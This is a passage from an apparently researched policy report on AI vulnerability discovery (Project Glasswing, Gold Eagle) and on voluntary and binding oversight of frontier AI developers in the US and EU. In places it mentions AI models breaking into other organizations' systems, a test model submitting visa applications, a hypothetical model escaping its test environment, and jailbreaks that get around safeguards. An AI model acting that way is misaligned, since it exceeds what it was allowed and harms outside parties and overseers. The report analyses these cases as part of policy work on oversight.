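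The shortage of inspectors is harder to fix. National authorities often lack the expertise and resources to supervise IT service providers, according to CyberMaterial's summary of ENISA's 2026 assessment. Authorities can concentrate on the riskiest companies and rely on independent auditors, but they compete with other employers for the same few specialists. ENISA cites an estimate that the EU was short of 299,000 cybersecurity specialists in 2024. EPA's plan to have sanitary inspectors check water utilities' computers ran into the same problem.

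### Voluntary sharing under a mandatory law

NIS2 keeps a role for voluntary partnership alongside its mandatory duties. Article 29 requires member states to ensure that companies can exchange threat information voluntarily, and to help them set up groups to do so. Joining a group is optional, but companies must tell the authorities when they join or leave. Under Article 30, companies can also voluntarily report near misses and lesser incidents without incurring extra obligations.

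The EU and the United States therefore differ in degree rather than in kind. American power and pipeline companies also have binding rules, and the EU still relies on voluntary sharing for most threat information, with results similar to those in the United States. In ENISA's 2025 survey, 81 percent of organizations shared information in some way, but at least half of those in newly covered fields such as wastewater, public administration and IT services did not.

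Governments and EU bodies also have trouble sharing information. In September 2026 the EU's Court of Auditors called "the insufficient exchange of information" the weak point of the bloc's €1.4 billion cybersecurity effort, Muncaster reports. The auditors blamed unclear roles, national security laws and the slow adoption of NIS2. They also found that two planned hubs for detecting attacks across borders were not yet operating because of procurement delays. Jacob Krell, an American security executive whom Muncaster quotes, thinks Europe should learn from CISA and recommends its Automated Indicator Sharing service as a model. That service, however, has had trouble keeping participants.

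## AI that finds software flaws, and the partnerships formed to fix them

Many of the intrusions described so far exploited weaknesses defenders already knew about, such as a stolen password or an update that nobody had installed. Software also contains flaws its makers haven't found, and finding the serious ones used to take rare skill. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find such flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Attackers could use such a model as easily as defenders, so Anthropic kept it from the public and gave selected organizations early access to fix their software. Three months later the federal government opened a clearinghouse for the flaws such models find.

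### A head start for about fifty organizations

Anthropic named the effort Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. It also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

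Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards good enough to stop the public from misusing the model, and it expected such abilities to spread before long. Defenders therefore had limited time to fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. The software developer Willison accepted that reasoning in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026).

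It made sense to start with large software companies because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it protects every customer who installs the update, even a water utility that doesn't know about Mythos. But the first group left out the companies that supply industrial control equipment to power plants and waterworks. These suppliers pressed for access, arguing that hackers often target their part of critical infrastructure, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026).

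Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still couldn't use the model in late April, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on it. In early May, European finance ministers discussed how their banks might get access, but left without an answer. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* attributes the refusal to Washington, so Anthropic may not have been the only one deciding who got access.

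### More flaws than people can fix

Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

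Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model lists possible flaws, and an outside security firm tries to reproduce each one and judges how serious it is. Anthropic then reports the real ones privately to the project's maintainers, who write a fix. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws the model rated serious. They confirmed 90.6 percent as real but only 62.4 percent as serious.

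The table shows what happened next. Most of the May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post by Coopersmith (2026) on a security mailing list. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) keeps up to date.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
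| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 23 weeks, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog of unpatched flaws nearly tripled because Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers make quietly, and some of the 3,225 reports it sent without an independent check may not describe real flaws. But a patch protects users only after they install it, and ENISA's survey found that this often takes months.

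The bottleneck is an externality of the kind Kunreuther and Heal described. A volunteer may spend a weekend on a fix that protects thousands of companies and get nothing for it. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. By contrast, companies benefit directly from fixing their own code, and those that used a publicly available Claude model on it patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

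Outsiders have had trouble judging the results. The security expert Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. The security company VulnCheck (2026) counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings in September, or 0.8 percent. That percentage is unfair to Anthropic because most of the findings had not yet reached a maintainer who could fix them.

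Schneier's complaint is harder to answer, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check the details against it. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that in May the company also let partners share their findings outside the coalition, which its original confidentiality terms had not allowed.

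### From a list of partners to an application form

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group covered power, water and healthcare, which the first group had largely missed. Anthropic also predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, and said that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need access to the best defensive tools.

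Anthropic was soon offering two newer models, Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse, for the public. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials apparently feared users could get around Fable's safeguards. GovConWire reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

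Defenders who had started to rely on Mythos 5 lost access to it for about two weeks. The Commerce Department then let around 100 American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use it again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and lifted the controls on June 30. CIO Dive reported that Fable 5 returned to general use, while Mythos 5 remained available only to trusted partners.

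In October Anthropic opened a larger program with three levels of access. Any qualifying security team can apply, which is fairer than a fixed list, but a utility with six employees and no security team has no one to submit an application.

### The clearinghouse that the Treasury leads

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on the day of the June expansion. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a voluntary AI cybersecurity clearinghouse for AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, opened on July 14, twelve days late. Section 3 sets up a separate voluntary arrangement for testing new models.

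The order doesn't explain why the Treasury leads. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) points out that the department already handled the government's partnership with banks, and that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. CISA, the obvious alternative, was about half-staffed. Alex Stamos, a security executive quoted in the article, would rather rebuild CISA, the agency Congress assigned this kind of work. Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on how researchers report flaws, says the Treasury lacks the relationships that such reporting depends on. CISA's role in helping to run Gold Eagle partly answers her objection.

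Suppose three companies use AI to scan the same open-source remote-access program, and all three find the same flaw. Without coordination, the volunteer who maintains the program receives three differently worded reports among dozens of others. Gold Eagle is meant to collect the reports, merge them, and validate them, which means checking that each reported flaw is real and discarding false reports. Analysts then rank the remaining flaws, so that one in a program that controls pumps comes before one in a photo editor.

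The maintainer still has to write the patch. Gold Eagle passes reports through an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University, where a federally funded team has coordinated such work for decades. Once a patch exists, the clearinghouse can tell operators about it and explain why it is urgent. It cannot order anyone to fix a flaw or install an update, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Officials also plan to use Mythos and other models to look for flaws themselves, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026).

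The last of these steps is probably the most useful, because the government knows which industries hostile states are trying to break into and can help volunteers, who don't know this, decide what to fix first. Moussouris doubts that the government can coordinate scanning, because researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thinks the worry about false reports is somewhat outdated, and Anthropic's figures support this. By November, outside firms had confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed.

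Moussouris also warns that the Carnegie Mellon team has too few analysts, which could leave reports waiting for weeks or months, and that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract hackers. The Treasury's own security record won't reassure everyone, since its financial crimes bureau took systems offline after a hack in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*). The hack has no reported connection to Gold Eagle.

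Companies have familiar reasons not to share information about their software flaws. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank that reports its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). The Record reports that, according to a senior official, Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 information-sharing law, which could lapse again in December. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley advises companies to check whether the law covers what they plan to share and, if it doesn't, to look for protection in Gold Eagle's own terms.

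At the launch, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws. CISA published a fact sheet about it in August. No public figures appear to exist for how many flaws it has received or helped to patch, although Moussouris had urged officials to set a baseline early so that people could tell whether Gold Eagle worked. Anthropic does have a public dashboard, which shows the backlog growing.

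### Warnings about the models themselves

Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI finds in other software. AI developers also need to warn each other about weaknesses in their own models and about people who misuse those models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement for this purpose in March 2025. Members can share information about flaws in their models, such as ways around safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model; and dangerous new capabilities.

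Voluntary sharing has worked best in small groups of companies that deal with each other repeatedly, and the agreement fits that pattern. It is still in place, but members share in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how much they share. Its legal protection is also uncertain, because the 2015 law's antitrust exemption covers cyber threats, and a trick that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus may not count as one.

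The federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a broader AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. Unlike most ISACs, it would be led by a government agency, the Department of Homeland Security. It would send warnings about AI security to every critical sector. Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention the proposal, and Wiley's September guide to new federal, state and private programs for sharing AI-discovered flaws doesn't list the AI-ISAC. Gold Eagle has taken over some of the center's intended work, but it doesn't replace a channel for warnings about attacks on AI models.

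### A rise in ordinary attacks

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or bought illicitly resold access to other models. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*, 2026). American bank regulators told Congress the same week that they were being vigilant (Bracken, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, 2026).

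The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the British agency did not consider them novel. It said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Glasswing and Gold Eagle therefore address a different problem, since finding unknown flaws does little for a utility whose staff still share one password. Keeping Mythos from the public also doesn't stop an attacker who uses an open model, though it may have kept the autumn's attacks from being worse.

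More attacks give companies more reason to protect themselves, but perhaps not enough. In the earlier two-firm model, where protection costs 22, doubling a firm's own breach risk to 0.4 makes protection worth buying whatever the neighbor does. But if the risk of infection from an unprotected neighbor also doubles, to 0.6, a firm with such a neighbor is again better off without protection. Faster attacks could plausibly increase both risks.

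Some operators can't install a patch quickly because they have to test it first. Geller (2026), in *OpenAI, Cisco debut tool that lets AI agents safely block vulnerability exploitation*, describes a November release that can protect systems during the testing. It should help companies with enough staff to run it.

### Who should decide who goes first?

The voluntary model fits this case better than most earlier cases. Anthropic and the operators both wanted fewer flaws in the operators' software. Anthropic paid for much of the scanning, which lowered the cost of protection, and partners joined without any legal duty. A mandate could hardly have moved faster, since no agency had the AI model or the expertise to use it at that scale.

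Cooperation has worked less well for fixing flaws, because the people who have to write the fixes often don't benefit from them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million to running its model and $4 million to open-source groups. Partners also use the model to write patches, but money for maintainers now looks scarcer than money for running the model. Anthropic acknowledged in June that it needed to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

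The main objection is that a private company, Anthropic, decided who would be protected first. According to Dialectica, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations said on CNN in April that this was not a tenable position for a private company. Just Security's *Convening Before the Crisis* argues that the public had to depend on one firm's judgment, and that companies can use such coalitions to gain an advantage or shut out rivals. Anthropic had a commercial interest, since partners would have to pay once their free credits ran out. Whatever Anthropic's motives, JPMorganChase could search its systems for flaws before other banks could, and those banks had no way to appeal.

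A former CISA employee makes a more practical criticism in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, writing that "Project Glasswing protects the protected." This underrates how much small operators benefit when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix their software. But a waterworks also depends on pump controllers that the first partners didn't make, and it may have nobody to install the updates. Executive Order 14409 directs CISA to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate, but CISA is still trying to hire the advisers it needs for this work.

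Officials would not necessarily have chosen more fairly. The government's June order cut off both American hospitals and foreign banks, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. Two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary restored some access in a letter that described the recipients only as "certain trusted partners," Fortune (2026) reported. An independent body with published criteria would be better than either the government or Anthropic. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might eventually take over the work, but in October the company was still deciding who qualified.

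## The 2026 voluntary arrangements for frontier AI developers in the United States

The federal government's first agreements with frontier AI developers were also voluntary. In July 2023 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had pledged to test models before release, share information about risks and protect the models from theft. Researchers led by Jennifer Wang later used public evidence to score how well 16 signatories had kept their pledges. The average was little more than half the available marks, and much lower for protection from theft. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to let a Commerce Department institute test their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute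 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and continued the testing. In 2025 CAISI found flaws that could have let an attacker take over a computer session run by OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. CAISI had no power to order the fix, but OpenAI had its own interest in protecting its product from attackers.

### Section 3 of the executive order, clause by clause

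Anthropic's Mythos and a similar OpenAI model changed the administration's approach, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave officials 60 days to arrange earlier and more regular access to such models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA led the work and had to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

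Clause (a) directs them to develop a classified benchmark for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, and to set a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA's director and White House officials. There is good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a published test would show foreign governments what the NSA considers dangerous. But secrecy means that AI developers have to ask whether their models are covered, whereas a power company can look up the 1,500-megawatt threshold in the grid standards and work out which rules apply to its plant. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

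Clause (b) describes what a developer may do under the voluntary framework. Suppose a company plans to release a new model to selected banks and hospitals on May 1 and to the public in July. In March, it can ask the government whether the model meets the threshold. If the model does, the company can give officials access from April 1, because the order allows up to 30 days of access before the release to "trusted partners," in this case the banks and hospitals.

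An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. A&O Shearman calls the cut to 30 the most significant change in the final version, and a compromise between officials who worried about national security and officials who opposed regulation. A longer period would have given agencies more time to secure their own systems, but a company competing with rivals would have been more likely to decline. The access must come with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against leaks or theft of the model by government insiders. These protections matter more than in ordinary information sharing because a stolen model is worth far more than a stolen list of suspicious servers.

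The developer and the government can then choose the trusted partners together. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic had drawn up the first list itself. The order gives officials a formal role in that choice, but A&O Shearman points out that it sets no criteria. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a hospital left off the list couldn't use it to challenge its exclusion.

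Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, permit or clearance for developing or releasing a model. If officials find something alarming during the 30 days, they therefore cannot use section 3 to delay the release or demand a fix. The clause does not limit their powers under other laws. Ten days after the order was signed, for example, the government used export controls to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models.

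### A framework the public can't read

On August 4, three days after the deadline, officials went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the framework was complete but that the White House would show it only to participating companies. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

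Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models (those users can reach only through the developer) that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will review it.

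Testing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate result than testing an early version, but any serious problem then turns up when the company has a launch date and the most reason to keep it. By then the company's own staff may have used the model for weeks. The framework reportedly deals with part of this by keeping submitted models in high-security environments and limiting employees' access during the review. That would be an advance, since an unreleased OpenAI model played a part in one of the summer's hacking incidents, but the limits would apply only after a company had submitted the model.

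The framework does not appear to cover open models, which anyone can download. Attackers used cheap open models in the autumn's wave of AI-assisted intrusions, and several of the strongest come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review. Nolan reports that some American developers of open models fear customers may prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

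Critics from different camps objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said of the framework: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated behind closed doors. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The critics have a strong case, because the reasons for hiding a benchmark don't apply to the procedures around it, such as who conducts a review and what happens to the results.

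The known reviews all began before the framework was finished. In June officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen the security of its two restricted models before allowing them back on the market. Forlini reports that they then worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google said on July 21 it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model. There appears to be no public list of models reviewed since August, or of any models the NSA's director has designated.

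### The Joint Commitment of September 29

Trump invited AI executives to the White House after several companies disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. On September 29, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump, who prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence," calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 pledges, did not sign.

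Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four steps:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
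3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a model under test escapes its closed environment and logs in to another company's server. The controls should raise an alarm. If the alarm takes six hours to go off, the internal team should find the cause and make sure engineers fix it. The auditor should later check whether the fix works, and the board committee should read the auditor's report. If the committee decides to launch the model anyway, the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to object. None of the four steps includes a report to the government, the public or the company that owns the server.

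The accord's structure resembles that of corporate financial auditing. After the Enron scandal, Congress required banks and other public companies to have independent audit committees and, in most cases, outside auditors who examine their financial controls. But financial auditors have accounting standards to check against, a federal board inspects their work, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord has none of these safeguards. Its auditors will work for the companies they examine, and in September they had no agreed standard to apply.

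Nobody announced a penalty for breaking the commitment or named an official to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding." Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when asked about oversight, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could go after bad actors, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The omission is striking because the FTC may have the best legal claim. It can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception. The FTC might make the same argument against a company that publicly promised an independent audit and never held one, although no court has tested that argument on the accord.

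Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). They have some reason to, since a disaster at one company would bring suspicion and perhaps regulation on all of them. But each company's audit report goes to its own board, so Google can't tell whether Meta's auditor found anything, a weakness the NIST framework shares.

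| | 2023 pledges | Framework under the 2026 order | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Seven companies at first | Any invited developer that agrees; no public list | Six companies |
| Main promise | Testing before release | Up to 30 days of government access | Controls, audits and board oversight |
| Who examines the models or controls | The company and outside testers | Officials from several agencies | The company and an auditor it hires |
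| What the public can read | The pledges | The order, but not the framework | The two-page text |
| Penalty for not taking part or breaking a promise | None | None | None |

The same day, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made government review of frontier models mandatory.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force in which CISA had no visible part. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and federal personnel chief Scott Kupor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists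 Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members.

The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on October 15, which began a 120-day window that ends on February 12, 2027. Gold (2026) writes in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers at the meeting. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability." According to a White House account, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

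The planned reporting system may be the most important part of its work. Michael is to build a channel for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The channel would fill a gap in the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders had already warned companies that week that late notification and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated." Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

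The warning didn't define "late," so an AI developer that wants to comply with the task force has to guess the deadline. CIRCIA, by comparison, gives infrastructure companies 72 hours to report a serious attack, and power companies have one hour. The task force itself can't punish a company that guesses wrong, but its leaders have some power to do so through their regular jobs, since Ferguson's agency can sue companies and Michael's department can decline to buy from them.

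By November the task force was also trying to encourage incident reporting by urging federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website. This resembles the liability shield in the 2015 information-sharing law, but it is narrower because, without Congress, the White House can't stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. OpenAI already faces a class action over one of the summer's hacks.

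Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported on December 6 that the accord's six signatories would hire outside auditors by December 31. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. This is faster progress than most of the voluntary programs described so far made, and the deadlines let outsiders notice if a company misses one. The companies will choose their auditors before settling what the auditors should check, which is a little odd. This could work well if the auditors help write the standards, but badly if each company picks an auditor who already favors its methods.

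Clayton may eventually let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The power industry's experience suggests that such a body needs legal backing, since nobody could enforce NERC's rules before the 2003 blackout and companies broke them.

### The case for moving without a law

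The administration's best argument for the accord is speed. It was signed in one meeting, while FERC took nearly seven years after the first official warning to approve better protection for small power plants, and CISA still has no final rule under CIRCIA. Frontier developers release new models every few months. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had already made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete and that consensus in Congress was "elusive." If Congress was not going to pass a law this year, the accord is an improvement even if companies follow only part of it.

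But the government can also issue binding rules quickly. TSA could issue binding orders three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack because Congress had already given it emergency powers. No agency has comparable authority over AI safety, and the administration has not asked for it.

Trump's other main argument is competition with China. He described a race with one winner and "no second place," and promised never to stifle the technology, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). This is a serious argument against a license that takes a year to obtain, but a weak one against requiring the accord's own four steps, since six leading companies have already said they can take them without falling behind. The added burden of a law would fall on a company that had planned not to keep its word. The companies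 could reply that such laws usually grow beyond their original requirements.

The accord leaves that possibility open, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Earlier cases differ. New York's financial regulator made much of the NIST framework binding within four years, but pipeline security guidelines stayed voluntary for nearly two decades, until an attack interrupted the flow of fuel.

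Critics doubt that companies will police themselves when it is expensive. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that the race between developers drives unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people," and called for legal liability and regulation. This is the externality problem again. Hiring an auditor costs a frontier developer very little, so most will probably do it. Postponing a model for three months because the auditor objects to it could cost a great deal, and nothing in the accord would make a company do that if its rivals kept going. Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, likewise argues in the Brookings Institution article *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that policy has to get AI companies to make decisions in the public interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but said that day that how to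 address the risks was "under discussion."

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, thinks self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require the industry to work with the government and others, as he writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The accord therefore probably changes the most careful companies least, and its value depends on how much it changes the others.

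### How voluntary is it?

All of this assumes that companies are free to refuse, but A&O Shearman advises developers that taking part in the model reviews may in practice be close to compulsory, because a company that declines risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their Lawfare analysis of the executive order "AI Governance by Phone Call."

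Federal officials can put pressure on an AI developer without an AI law, as they did with Anthropic in 2026. Early that year the Pentagon insisted on the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. That label restricts military contractors' use of a supplier, and officials had normally reserved it for foreign companies. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

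That dispute was over the terms of a contract, and the government was pressing a developer to loosen its limits. In June the government used export controls to press for tighter safeguards, which seems to have worked. Together the two episodes suggest that the government has considerable informal power over a large AI company, but uses it for whatever officials want at the time. A developer can't look up in advance what will prompt officials to use it. Other developers were presumably watching, and OpenAI worked closely with the government before its July release, perhaps partly because of what had just happened to its rival.

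CISA's requests to social media platforms raised a similar question, but CISA had no way to punish a refusal. The officials who deal with AI developers control large contracts and can restrict exports, so their requests are much harder to refuse. They have less leverage over a company that sells little to the government, and the least over a developer that has already published its model for anyone to download.

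Defenders of the voluntary arrangements can fairly say that this pressure gives the arrangements some force and can take effect in days. A licensing law would be slower, but it would normally include published criteria and a right of appeal. Anthropic had to go to court to contest the designation, and companies with less money might give in.

The testing center, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has also moved closer to the White House. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, according to unnamed sources in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from early November. The White House has an obvious interest in the test results, but a developer that has quarreled with the president may now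 hesitate to hand over an unreleased model, and the public has less reason to trust a favorable result for a developer that has had no such quarrel.

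## Binding duties on frontier AI developers in the states, Congress and the EU

Part of what the Joint Commitment's signatories promised in September 2026 was already law in California. Since January 2026 the state has required frontier AI developers to publish safety plans and report the most serious incidents. New York will have similar rules from January 1, 2027, and the European Union has had its own since August 2025. Congress has passed nothing comparable, though its members had made three serious proposals by early December. The existing laws all let developers write much of their own safety plans, but they differ in what officials can do about a bad plan.

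### California: a fine for breaking your own plan

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state lawmakers then shifted from liability toward transparency. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the successor, SB 53, "very light-touch."

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does to prevent one, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people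 or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident counts only if the model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control.

When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company. The federal reviews of nearly finished models don't cover this earlier internal use.

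SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework, but a large developer that fails to follow its own can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This works like the NIST framework's target profile with a fine for missing the target, and it gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. A developer probably can't be fined for releasing a model that fails a certain test if it promised only to "consider" the results, but it can be if it promised to hold back any model that fails. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

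In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had complied because it read the framework as requiring them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Only the state attorney general can sue over such a violation, and a court would then have to interpret a framework that OpenAI wrote itself.

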